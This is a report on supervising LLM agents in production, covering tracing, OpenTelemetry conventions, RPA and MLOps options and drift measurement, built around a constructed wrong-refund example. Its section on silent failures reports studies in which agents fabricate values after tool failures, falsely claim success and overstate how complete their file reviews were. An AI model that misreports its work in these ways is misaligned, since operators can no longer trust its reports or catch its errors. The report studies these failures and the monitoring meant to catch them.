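# Monitoring LLM agents: extending RPA, DevOps and MLOps tools, buying purpose-built products, or building in-house

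## What it takes to supervise an agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over several steps and chooses which tools to call. The tools may search a database, send an email, edit a file or move money. Customer support is a typical use. IBM's *What is AgentOps?* describes an agent that watches incoming emails, searches the company's knowledge base and opens tickets on its own. An organisation that hands over such work still has to supervise the agent, which means seeing what it does, judging whether it was right, and stepping in when it was not. To do this, the organisation can extend software it already owns, buy products made for agents, or build its own.

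### How a run unfolds

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the code around the model, puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message to the user instead of another tool call. At that point, Bolin writes, the work is complete "from the agent's perspective". The loop he describes has no step that checks the final message against what actually happened.

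A run is one execution of this cycle, from the request to the final result. A step is a single model call, tool call or handover to another agent during a run.

A script follows a path that a programmer fixed in advance. In robotic process automation (RPA), the standard office example, software robots click and type through a procedure, and anyone who reads the script knows what they will attempt next. A classifier, such as a model that marks each card payment as suspicious or not, is harder to predict, but it gives one output per input in a known format, and its owner can later compare that output with the truth. An agent's path and number of steps are not known beforehand. Dong, Lu and Zhu point out in *AgentOps* (2024) that the same request can also produce different behaviour on different days.

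Many deployed systems fall somewhere between a script and an agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, where prewritten code controls when to call the model and the tools, from agents, where the model directs the process itself. The closer a system is to a workflow, the more of the older supervision methods still apply.

### What the records look like

A running system emits telemetry, which consists of logs, metrics and traces. Traces matter most for agents. A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one timed operation. OpenTelemetry, the open standard for producing and exchanging telemetry, describes this structure in its documentation page *Traces*. A span has a name, a start time, an end time, an identifier and, usually, the identifier of a parent span. It can also carry attributes, which are key-value pairs that a developer attaches, such as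 a customer number. The span with no parent is the root and covers the whole operation. All spans with the same trace identifier, linked from child to parent, form the trace. For an agent, one trace normally corresponds to one run.

Every span also has one of three statuses. "Error" means there was a technical failure, such as a server returning a failure code. "Unset", the default, means the operation finished without an error. "Ok" means a developer explicitly marked the operation as successful. An operation can therefore finish without an "Error" status and still have been the wrong thing to do.

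### A refund that goes wrong

In this constructed example, a customer writes to an online shop: "I sent back the headphones. Please refund my £60." The shop's agent can look up accounts, list orders and issue refunds.

| Step | Type | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | Reads the message, requests an account lookup | No error |
| 2 | Tool call | Account lookup returns the right customer | No error |
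| 3 | Model call | Requests the customer's orders | No error |
| 4 | Tool call | Order list returns order A (headphones, £60) and order B (laptop, £600) | No error |
| 5 | Model call | Selects order B, requests a full refund | No error |
| 6 | Tool call | Payment service refunds £600 for order B | No error |
| 7 | Model call | Writes "Your refund has been processed" and ends the run | No error |

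Each component worked correctly. The payment service accepted the £600 refund because the customer had paid that amount for order B. The run took no longer and cost no more than a correct one would have, and its closing message was literally true. A dashboard of error rates and response times would show a successful run, and the customer, who received ten times too much, has little reason to report the error.

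*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for running agents, gives two examples of failures in which every call returns a success code. In one, a clinic's scheduling agent cancels a patient's appointment before confirming a new one, then finds no free slot. In the other, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. Conventional anomaly detection on logs and traces does not check whether the calls were made in the right order or whether a decision made sense.

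### Software errors and silent failures

A software error appears in the telemetry as a failure code, a timeout or a crash. A silent failure is a run in which the agent does the wrong thing but the telemetry shows none of these signs, so an alert based on failure codes does not fire.

A tool can fail silently, returning a wrong response with no error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measures such failures in 15 real APIs. The missing error signal affects how the agent behaves as well as what the operator sees. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a tool's failure honestly when they are told of it. Agents asserted a value they did not have, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, varying with the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the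 failure. Similarly, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6 to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, typically because the agent accepted bad data when it first appeared.

An agent can also claim to have completed an action when it hasn't, even if its tools work perfectly. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and looked for it in 9,876 recorded runs by eight models on simulated customer-service tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45 to 48% of failed runs. Most runs succeeded, so the 616 false successes made up about 6% of all runs. In the telecom tasks, the agent claimed success in only 3% of failed runs. This may be because the simulated customer could check the system's state independently, though Advani warns that one domain with 15 cases cannot establish the cause.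 The labels are based on phrases in the closing messages and matched human judgement in 91.5% of a hand-checked sample of 200.

Newer models still overstate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, sets of files to review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. An agent's own report is therefore poor evidence of what it did, and the recorded tool calls are much better evidence.

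Comparing the report with the tool calls would not have caught the £600 refund, though, because the two agree. The tool calls didn't match the customer's request. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on another kind of failure, "corrupt success", in which the final state is correct but the agent broke a rule on the way. An example would be the shop's agent refunding the right £60 after skipping a mandatory identity check.

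Evidence from systems in daily use is thinner. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that he owns and runs. In one, a logging bug stored an error page where the agent expected news, and the model used it to write an analysis of a "platform crisis" that had not happened. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents. A person reading the output caught about 70% of them, after they had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The evidence comes from a single system, and Wu drafted the paper with an AI model's help. Because he selected the incidents for being silent, they can't be used to estimate what share of failures are silent, but they do show how long a silent failure can last when nobody happens to check the output.

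### Observe, evaluate, intervene

Writers on agent operations divide the work similarly. *The Future of Agentic Supervision*, a study by the consultancy Artefact, has three stages: observe, evaluate, and monitor and manage incidents. Wang and colleagues have four because they split evaluation into noticing that something is wrong and finding the step that caused it. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes auditability, runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight among its principles for agents. The refund run shows what each task requires.

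If the shop recorded only names, times and statuses, the run would appear as seven rows with no visible problem. To observe the run, the shop also needs the customer's message, the two orders that the tool returned, and the arguments of the refund call (order B, £600). Wang and colleagues argue more generally that agent traces must include the inputs and outputs generated at each step, since these differ from run to run. Span attributes can hold this data, but someone has to decide to record it. Even then, the trace would establish only what happened, and the shop would have to guess why the model selected order B at step 5. Observability is how far telemetry lets someone work out both what happened and why.

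An evaluation can easily miss the error in this run. Dong and colleagues list three things to assess: the final response, a single step, or the trajectory (the whole path). The final response passes because it is polite, relevant and true. A check on step 5 also passes if it covers only the choice of tool, because the refund tool was the right one. A trajectory check passes if it only compares the sequence of tools with the expected one, because a correct run would also go from account to orders to refund. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concluded from a joint testing exercise that the trajectory deserves as much assessment as the outcome. That is sound advice, but in this run it helps only if the assessment covers the content of the calls.

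Comparing the refund's arguments with the customer's words exposes the fault. Here, a simple rule that flags any refund larger than the amount in the message would be enough. If the customer had written only "please refund the headphones", there would be no amount to compare, and the shop would need a person or an LLM judge (a second language model that scores the output or trace of the first) to read the exchange. Evaluation should also locate the cause. The money moved at step 6, but the mistake happened at step 5, so a developer looking for a bug in the payment service would find none.

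The shop's options for intervening depend on timing. Before step 6, the harness could hold the refund until an employee approves it. After step 6, the shop can only try to recover £540 from a customer who has already been told that everything is in order. Wang and colleagues tested the difference with 32 small tasks, including a group in order processing, and ran each task three times. They planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs, for example by making the agent select the wrong one of two orders. Every change to an order left a permanent entry in an audit record.

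With no intervention, 25% of runs ended in the correct state and 50% avoided unsafe operations. Repair after the run raised the share ending in the correct state to 99%, but the share avoiding unsafe operations stayed at 50% because the agent had already changed the wrong order. Letting a monitor interrupt the run midway raised that share to 87.5%. In the runs that still failed, the harmful action had become irreversible before the next checkpoint.

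The size of that gain is a poor forecast for live systems, because the monitor caught all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms. A monitor is unlikely to do nearly as well with unplanned faults. The limit on late repair does apply to live systems, because an email, a payment or a file deletion cannot always be undone. Artefact observes that checking each step by hand would be more draining than doing the job oneself, so a shop would probably hold only refunds above some threshold for approval. A £100 threshold would have stopped this run, but it would have let through a mistaken refund of £90.

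### The options

An organisation can get software that does all this in five ways. It can extend an RPA platform, which runs and oversees scripted robots, to show agents alongside them. It can extend a DevOps monitoring tool, which tracks the speed and health of running software, by sending it the spans that agents produce. It can extend an MLOps platform, which manages machine-learning models from training to live use, to record and score agent runs. It can buy a purpose-built tool for tracing and evaluating language-model applications and agents. Or it can build and maintain its own monitoring in-house.

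Companies often mix these approaches, and the categories overlap. The companies that Artefact interviewed were using existing RPA, DevOps and MLOps tools or experimenting with custom builds. IBM, which sells software in this field, built its own agent monitoring on top of OpenTelemetry, a standard that conventional monitoring also uses. Wang and colleagues include MLflow, which began in traditional machine learning, in their list of agent tools, and Dong and colleagues include Datadog, a DevOps monitoring product, in theirs.

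Advocates of the three approaches disagree first about records. Some think an existing tool captures enough once developers add attributes such as the order number and the amount, while others think agents need a different kind of record. They also disagree about whether anyone can find the wrong refund among thousands of clean traces, and whether the check for such errors should come from a vendor that has seen many agents or from the shop that knows its own refund policy. Another dispute is about when the check should happen, because a product that displays a trace afterwards cannot hold a payment. The remaining disputes are about cost, dependence on a supplier, and how satisfied users are with their choice.

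## The case for extending RPA platforms

Companies that use robotic process automation (RPA) already supervise software that works unattended in their business systems. They can start and stop it, they have a record of what it finished, and they have people who handle the cases it couldn't. Those who favour extending an RPA platform argue that agents need the same supervision, so a company should add agents to the system it has before it buys or builds a second one.

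### How a controller oversees scripted robots

An RPA platform has a central controller that hands out work to the robots and records the results. UiPath, a large RPA vendor, calls its controller Orchestrator. A trigger, such as a time of day, starts a job, which is one run of a script. Work usually waits in a queue, where each item is one case, such as an invoice or a refund request, with a priority, a deadline and a status. A robot takes an item, works through its script and marks the item as successful or failed. When the script has to log in to another system, Orchestrator can fetch the password from a secure store, so developers don't have to write it into the script.

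The controller's logs mostly track the progress of work. According to UiPath's *Data Export data model*, which lists the fields customers can export, a job record holds the names of the process, robot and machine, the start and end times, and a state such as "Running", "Faulted" or "Successful". A queue item's record adds the number of attempts and, if the item failed, the exception type and reason.

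RPA developers usually sort failures into two types. A system exception, which UiPath calls an application exception, is a technical fault. A business exception means the data is incomplete or breaks a rule. In UiPath's example, a robot copies employees' phone numbers into a finance application. If the application freezes, the robot can't find the field to fill in. Another attempt may work, so UiPath's Orchestrator retries the item if the queue has automatic retries switched on. If a phone number lacks a digit, the application will reject it however often the robot tries. Orchestrator doesn't retry business exceptions by default, and UiPath suggests notifying a person instead.

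Orchestrator relies on the developer's script to report a failure and label its type. A case therefore reaches a person only if the developer anticipated the problem or some software stopped with an error.

### What carries over to agents

UiPath runs an agent as an Orchestrator job, so operators see it move through the states they know from scripted robots. According to UiPath's *Agents user guide*, coded agents follow the same governance principles as ordinary processes. Staff can schedule and monitor them in the same place, and Orchestrator can supply their access keys from a store such as CyberArk. Developers can also build in interrupt points, where the agent pauses until an employee reviews a task in Action Center and makes a decision. The agent then resumes from where it stopped.

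This saves a good deal of work for a company that already runs such a platform. The online shop could make its refund agent pause before every large payment and send the request to the people who already handle failed robot cases. Those people may matter more than the software. Consultants at Artefact, which sells AI deployment services, argue that business staff will have to own the supervision of agents, because responding to an incident often takes knowledge of the business. RPA teams are used to this. If a phone number is missing a digit, for example, the personnel department has to deal with it, because a programmer can do little about it. Artefact also reports that companies with mature software and data governance had a head start with agents.

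Existing permissions help less. A credential determines which systems an agent can enter, so one that allows a £60 refund will also allow a £600 refund unless the payment service has its own limit.

Advocates also say that an RPA platform can confine an agent to one step of a fixed process. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how many established RPA and workflow platforms now offer blocks that call an agent in the middle of a workflow, for example to draft a reply to a customer or route a message to the right employee. Maestro, UiPath's tool for running whole business processes, works this way. UiPath's *Using agents in Maestro* explains that the agent appears as a "service task" in a process diagram. Maestro passes it defined inputs, and its output determines which branch the process takes next. The agent chooses its own path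 inside the task, but a developer has set out the rest of the process. Geene, a UiPath executive, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that rules therefore apply to both the agent and the process, and that an agent escalates when it isn't certain what to do.

### What UiPath records of an agent's steps

A job log would show the refund run as one job with a process name, a start time, an end time and, presumably, the state "Successful". It would not include the order number or the refund amount. UiPath's separate agent trace would include both, because it stores the arguments of each tool call.

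UiPath's *Agent traces* and the export documentation describe in some detail what that trace holds. The span for the whole run contains the prompts, the input and the final output. The span for a model call lists the model, its settings, the tool calls it requested and the number of tokens (units of text) it used. The span for a tool call has the tool's name, the arguments and the result. UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails* adds that if a guardrail (an automatic check that can log or block an action) fires, the trace shows the type of detection and its severity. A reviewer could therefore compare the customer's message with the two orders and the £600 refund. Wang and colleagues consider this step-by-step content essential for agents, so an RPA platform need not record less than a purpose-built product.

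The statuses could mislead that reviewer, though. UiPath exports spans as either OK or ERROR and lacks OpenTelemetry's neutral "Unset" status for steps that merely finished. Every step of the refund run would probably be marked OK, even though nobody had judged it successful.

Permissions and retention settings affect whether the right person can see the trace. An employee with permission to view jobs but not logs sees only some details of a span, such as its name and type, so an RPA operations team may need wider access before it can supervise agents. UiPath keeps spans for 90 days by default, and an administrator's only other options are seven days and one day. Job records follow a separate schedule, so a company that keeps traces for one day and completed jobs for the default 30 could look up a three-day-old refund and find a successful job with no trace.

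A company can keep traces past the limit by exporting them or by attaching feedback to a trace, which exempts the whole trace from the deletion schedule. UiPath also offers an audit log of model calls with their inputs and outputs. Nobody can restore a deleted span, so companies that expect disputes months after the event should decide how to keep their records before the agent goes live.

All of this comes from UiPath's own documentation, which describes features but does not test how well they work. It is also not evidence about competing platforms such as Automation Anywhere, SS&C Blue Prism, or Microsoft's Power Automate with Copilot Studio. A buyer would need the equivalent list of fields from each vendor, since "agent monitoring" could mean a job record or a full trace.

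### Agents built elsewhere

How much an RPA platform records also depends on where the agent runs. UiPath lets developers write an agent with outside frameworks, including LangGraph, LlamaIndex and OpenAI's agent library, then package it and run it on UiPath's platform. The trace then has the same structure as for an agent built with UiPath's own visual tools. However, UiPath says developers must mark any custom step in their code, or it won't appear in the trace. If the shop's developers wrote their own function to choose between order A and order B and forgot to mark it, the trace would lack the step where the mistake happened.

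Maestro can also call an agent that stays on another company's platform, such as Databricks, and wait for its answer. When UiPath (2025) announced an integration with Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, it promised workflows that span both companies' agents. However, calling an agent is a much weaker form of oversight than seeing its steps. UiPath directs customers who want traces of these external agents to the customers' own observability platform, which receives them through Data Export. UiPath describes its central page for monitoring agents as a registry of UiPath agents. Customers who host the software themselves have fewer options. According to UiPath's *Maestro feature availability*, that edition supports external agents from only four suppliers, Google Vertex, Azure Foundry, Databricks and Snowflake.

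UiPath also supports exporting traces to any tool that accepts the OpenTelemetry format, and mentions LangSmith and Langfuse, two products made for tracing language-model applications. A company with agents on several platforms would probably use such a tool for traces and keep the RPA platform for schedules, credentials and human tasks.

### Robots and agents on the same tasks

Keeping robots and agents on one platform makes most sense if companies continue to use both. Two small studies suggest they should, at least for routine work. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compares UiPath with Anthropic's computer-use agent, which operates a desktop by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and the tasks came from a website where RPA developers practise.

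| Task | UiPath robot: successes, average time | Agent: successes, average time | Development time, robot and agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy spreadsheet rows into a web form whose layout keeps changing | 10 of 10, 140 s | 0 of 1 | 40 min, not achieved |
| Watch a share price and report a fall below $70 | 10 of 10, 54 s | 9 of 10, 110 s | 38 min, 10 min |
| Copy details from four invoices into a file | 10 of 10, 20 s | 6 of 10, 203 s | 240 min, 15 min |

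The robot was clearly faster. It also failed less often, but with ten runs per task even the gap on invoices is not statistically significant (p = 0.087). On the web form, the agent found the right fields after each change of layout but the application around it froze, so its failure there had little to do with its judgement. On the invoices, it sometimes opened an office program it didn't need, and the run usually failed after that. The agent's automations took less time to develop, but the times come from one developer who built each automation once, had to learn to use text recognition for the invoice task and lost an hour to a mistake. One of the three authors works at Pointee, a company that helped with the research, and the authors declare no competing interests.

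*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compares a scripted robot with an LLM agent on a real task. A doctor in Brazil needed breast-scan reports from a laboratory's website, which had no connection to her own system. The robot used Playwright, a free browser-automation library, and the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model from 2025. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, seven days apart.

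There were 142 reports to collect over the two rounds. The robot found all of them but also downloaded five wrong documents. The agent found 137 and downloaded 11 wrong ones. The agent took 207 seconds per patient and cost $0.19 per report, compared with 16 seconds and $0.03 for the robot. The website's layout didn't change during the study, so the study didn't test the adaptability that is supposed to justify the agent's cost. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but they are less likely to close the gap in speed and cost, because an agent has to query a model before each click and a script doesn't.

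Neither study tested whether an RPA platform's monitoring would have caught the agent's errors. Schulz and colleagues did find the cause of the robot's errors, but not of the agent's. They first suspected that the size of the browser window had caused the robot's wrong downloads. They then found in the logs that the script sometimes picked the wrong section of the page, and after they corrected the rule, the problem did not return. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and instructions were the same, and the researchers left the cause to future work.

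Schulz and colleagues also report that the agent had a "complete download rate" of 100%, meaning that it collected every expected report for every registered patient. This is consistent with the five missed reports only if a patient counts as complete when either round found everything. A manager whose dashboard showed only the completion rate would have had no reason to look for the missed reports.

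### When the right path isn't known in advance

Critics of this option object that RPA exception handling requires someone to know the correct path beforehand. A developer can go through a robot's script line by line and ask what might go wrong, but an agent has no script. The refund run would have passed both kinds of check. The payment service worked, so there was no system exception. Order B was complete and genuine, so a check for missing or invalid data would not have flagged it. Having the agent escalate would help only if it had doubts, and nothing in that run suggests that it did.

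Advocates reply that a developer needn't know how the agent reached its answer as long as ordinary code can check it. Suppose the shop redesigned its process so that the agent only reads the customer's message and returns an order number. A scripted step then looks for that order in the warehouse's list of returned goods. The laptop in order B never came back, so the script raises a business exception and an employee gets the case before any money moves. If the order does match a return, a robot pays the recorded amount, so the agent never uses the payment service.

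This is a good reply for refunds on returned goods, because the warehouse has an independent record of what came back. It is much less useful for late-delivery compensation, because no list contains the right amount. The shop must either send every request to an employee or trust the agent's judgement. Artefact's study warns that companies which rely too long on deterministic logic can end up limited to narrow, tightly controlled workflows. Some companies will gladly accept that limit, but they give up part of what makes agents attractive.

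A narrow task doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Schulz and colleagues had moved filtering, downloading and duplicate checks into ordinary code and required the agent to return results in a fixed format. The agent still missed reports, and a result that lists one report instead of two still fits the format. Catching such an omission requires an independent count of the reports on the website, and a developer who can get that count with a script may not need the agent. Putting an agent inside a fixed process therefore works best where code can check an answer much more easily than it can produce one, as when a customer's loosely worded request has to match a return that the warehouse has already logged.

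## The case for extending DevOps and MLOps tools

The shop's agent is only one of the programs involved in a refund. It calls an order service and a payment service, each with a database, and the shop's engineers were probably monitoring all of these before the shop added the agent. DevOps monitoring tools follow requests through chains of services like this, so engineers who use one have an obvious reason to add the agent's steps to it. Data scientists, by contrast, tend to see an agent as a model with tools attached, and their MLOps platforms already help them compare versions of a model and notice when its behaviour changes.

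### How a trace crosses from one program to another

DevOps tools rely on distributed tracing, which assembles one trace from spans that separate programs produce. Each program needs the trace identifier and the parent span's identifier to link its spans to the rest.

Passing these identifiers from one program to the next is the hard part. Suppose a customer asks on the shop's chat page whether a parcel has left the warehouse.

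1. The web server receives the question. The request has no trace identifier yet, so the server's instrumentation generates a random one and opens a root span, A.
2. The web server forwards the question to the agent, which runs as a separate program. The instrumentation adds a header to this call with the trace identifier and A's span identifier. The usual format for the header is a web standard called W3C Trace Context.
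3. The agent's instrumentation reads the header, opens span B with the same trace identifier, and records A as its parent.
4. When the agent looks up the order, its instrumentation opens a span for the tool call and sends that span's identifier to the order service in a new header. The order service opens its own span beneath it, and another for its database query.
5. Each program sends its finished spans to the monitoring tool separately. The tool collects the spans with the same trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

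Context propagation is the engineering term for passing identifiers from one program to the next like this. If a program drops the header, the next program generates a new trace identifier, and the monitoring tool displays two unrelated traces.

*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap in a system of six agents that IBM built for IT operations staff. Five of the agents record their model and tool calls with software that builds on OpenTelemetry. When an answer is wrong, these records can show whether the choice of agent, a tool call or a model call led to it. However, the agents don't yet pass trace context to one another, and each writes its own log, so anyone following a request from agent to agent has to join the logs first. IBM sells monitoring software, so companies with less experience can expect the same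 problem.

### A vocabulary for agent steps

The identifiers determine the shape of the tree, but engineers also need to know what each span represents. If one team labels a model call "completion" and another labels it "llm_request", a dashboard will count them as different operations. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are lists of agreed names for operations and attributes. One set covers generative AI, and three of its operations cover most of what an agent does.

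| Operation | What the span covers | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| `chat` | One call to a model | Steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Steps 2, 4 and 6 |
| `invoke_agent` | One invocation of an agent, with the other spans beneath it | The whole run |

According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model call either generates a response or requests a tool call. In the refund run, step 5 would therefore be a `chat` span, in which the model requests the refund, and step 6 an `execute_tool` span, in which the tool pays it.

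The conventions require identifying details but leave message content optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires an `invoke_agent` span to include the operation and the model's provider. Instrumentation must also add the agent's name, its version and the conversation's identifier when these are available. Token counts are only recommended, and messages are opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* uses Copilot, the coding assistant in the VS Code editor, as an example. Copilot's telemetry omits prompts and tool arguments by default because they may contain sensitive data, and a developer has to turn on a setting to capture them. If the shop's instrumentation had the same default and nobody changed it, engineers could see that the agent had called the refund tool, but not for which order or how much.

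OpenTelemetry as a whole is mature. In May, Datadog's monthly newsletter *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the project had graduated within the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, reaching the foundation's highest level. OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for AI is much less settled. All of its own attributes have the status "Development" in the specification, although it also includes a few stable ones defined elsewhere, such as the type of error. In June, Datadog reported that the project was moving the AI definitions into a separate repository, where the group responsible could change them without waiting for the main release cycle. The old documentation page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now contains only a notice with a link to the new location.

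That repository still had no official release as of August 21, 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability Tester* warns teams to expect changes to names and attributes and advises them to pin the version their instrumentation uses.

Such changes have already happened. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and each later release through version 1.41 changed the AI conventions again (Greptime, 2026). A dashboard that filters on the old name would stop counting spans from an updated program without showing an error. To protect existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry asks older instrumentation to keep its old names unless an operator opts in to the new ones. A company with one old and one new agent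 framework may therefore receive both sets of names. Converters can help, and OpenTelemetry has released one for two competing vocabularies.

Someone also has to write the code that produces the spans. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this means finding places in an agent framework where instrumentation can attach, translating the framework's operations into the agreed names, testing the result, and repeating the work as the framework changes. Each framework takes substantial engineering time, and OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work while engineers review the plan and the code. Datadog's July newsletter, *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), reports that OpenTelemetry's demonstration application now includes a fully instrumented set of agent software, which gives developers a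 working example to copy.

### When the fault lies outside the agent

The best argument for putting agent spans in a DevOps tool is that an agent can reason correctly and still give a wrong answer because a system it relies on failed. In this constructed trace of the parcel question, the agent tells the customer that the parcel hasn't left the warehouse, although it left that morning.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Program | Time | Status |
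|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Handle chat message | Web server | 6.1 s | Unset |
| B | A | `invoke_agent` | Agent | 6.0 s | Unset |
| C | B | `chat`: request an order lookup | Agent | 0.9 s | Unset |
| D | B | `execute_tool`: order lookup | Agent | 4.2 s | Unset |
| E | D | Fetch order | Order service | 4.1 s | Unset |
| F | E | Query database | Order service | 4.0 s | Error |
| G | E | Read yesterday's saved copy | Order service | 0.1 s | Unset |
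| H | B | `chat`: write the answer | Agent | 0.8 s | Unset |

The database query timed out after four seconds, so the order service returned yesterday's saved copy with a success code. A developer who saw only the agent's own spans (B, C, D and H) would find a slow lookup with an outdated result, and might waste a day rewriting the prompt. Span F points to the database, and the same tool probably also records the database's load and recent software changes.

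Even Fiddler, a company that specialises in monitoring AI, accepts the value of this link. Its *OpenTelemetry for AI Observability* gives the example of engineers using a single trace to link a slow model call to a network fault or to the model provider's limit on requests.

Several DevOps vendors have built products around the idea. Sentry's *AI agent observability* describes a library that detects common agent frameworks after a few lines of configuration and creates the spans itself. The agent's spans appear inside the traces Sentry already collects for web requests and database queries. Ready-made dashboards show the number of runs, their duration, their token use and the error rate of each tool. However, Sentry's names don't fully match the OpenTelemetry standard. For spans that developers create by hand, Sentry uses `gen_ai.request` for every model call, but OpenTelemetry's list of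 operations contains no "request". A query written for Sentry might therefore need changes to work elsewhere.

Datadog accepts standard OpenTelemetry spans, so customers can send agent traces without installing Datadog's own library, according to its *OpenTelemetry Instrumentation*. Datadog converts the standard attributes into its own fields for response time, tokens and cost, and displays the traces alongside those of ordinary applications.

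Honeycomb has focused on systems with several agents. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb* describes the company's Agent Timeline, which shows model calls, tool calls, handovers and their effects on other systems in one view. The view depends on careful instrumentation, so Honeycomb asks developers to record each handover in the agent that makes the call and to give every agent its own name. Spans from unnamed agents appear as "Unknown".

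Honeycomb also advises developers to copy the error status of a failed tool call to its parent span. This makes failed tool calls easier to spot at the top of a trace. It would also mark a run with an error even if the agent retried the tool and gave the right answer. It would change nothing in the parcel trace, because the order service did not pass the database error on to the tool call.

In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Datadog engineer Groves (2026) argues that spans that follow the conventions pass automatically through a company's existing rules for collecting, sampling and redacting telemetry. The team doesn't have to set up a second pipeline. But those rules may suit web requests better than agents. Many companies keep every trace that contains an error or takes unusually long, and only a small sample of the rest. If the shop kept one ordinary trace in a hundred, it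 would have a 99% chance of discarding the refund run.

*Towards an Agent Operating System*, by IBM researchers Steinder and Franke (2026), makes a historical argument for extending existing platforms. When software moved from single machines to the cloud, Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, built on Linux's isolation and permissions rather than replacing them. The paper proposes thirteen building blocks for running agents, each adapted from an older one, and describes open-source prototypes that run some of them on existing cloud platforms. This is good evidence that extension is technically feasible. Neither the paper nor the vendors' descriptions show whether engineers diagnose faulty agents faster with a joint trace than with separate tools, which would take a controlled comparison to settle.

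### What MLOps platforms keep track of

MLOps platforms were first built for models that companies train themselves, such as a classifier that flags suspicious card payments. A data scientist may train such a model fifty times with different data and settings. Experiment tracking records each attempt's code and data versions, settings, accuracy and model file. Without these records, the team may be unable to work out how it produced the model now in use. A model registry stores the versions worth keeping and labels the one in live use, so the team can switch back if a replacement performs poorly.

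Most companies rent the language model inside their agent from a provider rather than train it, and change the prompt, the tool descriptions, the choice of model and its settings. Any of these changes can alter the agent's behaviour, so MLOps advocates treat each combination as a new version to record and compare. Suppose the shop rewrites its refund instructions on Monday and complaints start on Tuesday. If the record of each run includes its version, a developer can find the runs from before and after the change, then give both versions the same past requests to see whether the new instructions caused the complaints.

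An agent's behaviour can change because the provider has changed the model. A company may request a model by a general name and receive answers from a particular dated version. OpenTelemetry's vocabulary has separate attributes for the model requested and the model that responded, which in its own examples are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". A team that records both can check whether a change in behaviour coincided with a change of model.

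### Measuring drift

A bank may learn only weeks later that a payment was fraudulent, so it can't directly measure the current accuracy of its fraud classifier. Drift monitoring provides an earlier signal by comparing recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period and raising an alert if the two differ too much.

A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. The analyst sorts the data from each period into the same categories, calculates each category's share, and adds up one term per category:

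PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The shop could apply this to its agent's choice of tool. In this hypothetical example, the agent used to finish 80% of its cases with the refund tool and pass 20% to an employee. This month it finished 60% with the tool and passed on 40%.

| Tool | Old share | New share | New − old | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refund | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.2877 | 0.0575 |
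| Pass to employee | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.6931 | 0.1386 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.1962 |

The index is about 0.20. Both factors in a term are negative when a share falls and positive when it rises, so no term can be negative and changes never cancel out. The smaller category contributes more here because it doubled, while the larger one shrank by only a quarter. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one, so the shop's 0.20 would justify a closer look.

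That closer look could show that customers started asking harder questions after Christmas, that a new prompt made the agent more cautious, or that the order lookup began to fail and the agent passed on cases it couldn't complete. The index would be 0.20 in each case. It measures a change across the whole population of runs and doesn't identify individual runs that went wrong.

It can also miss errors completely. If the agent started refunding the wrong order in 50 of every 1,000 runs but used its two tools as often as before, the index for tool choice would be exactly zero. Tracking the size of refunds would help only a little. If refunds above £500 rose from 1% to 2% of the total, the index would be about 0.007, far below any usual alert level. If ten of a month's 1,000 refunds would have exceeded £500 anyway, the £600 refund on its own would move the index by about 0.0001.

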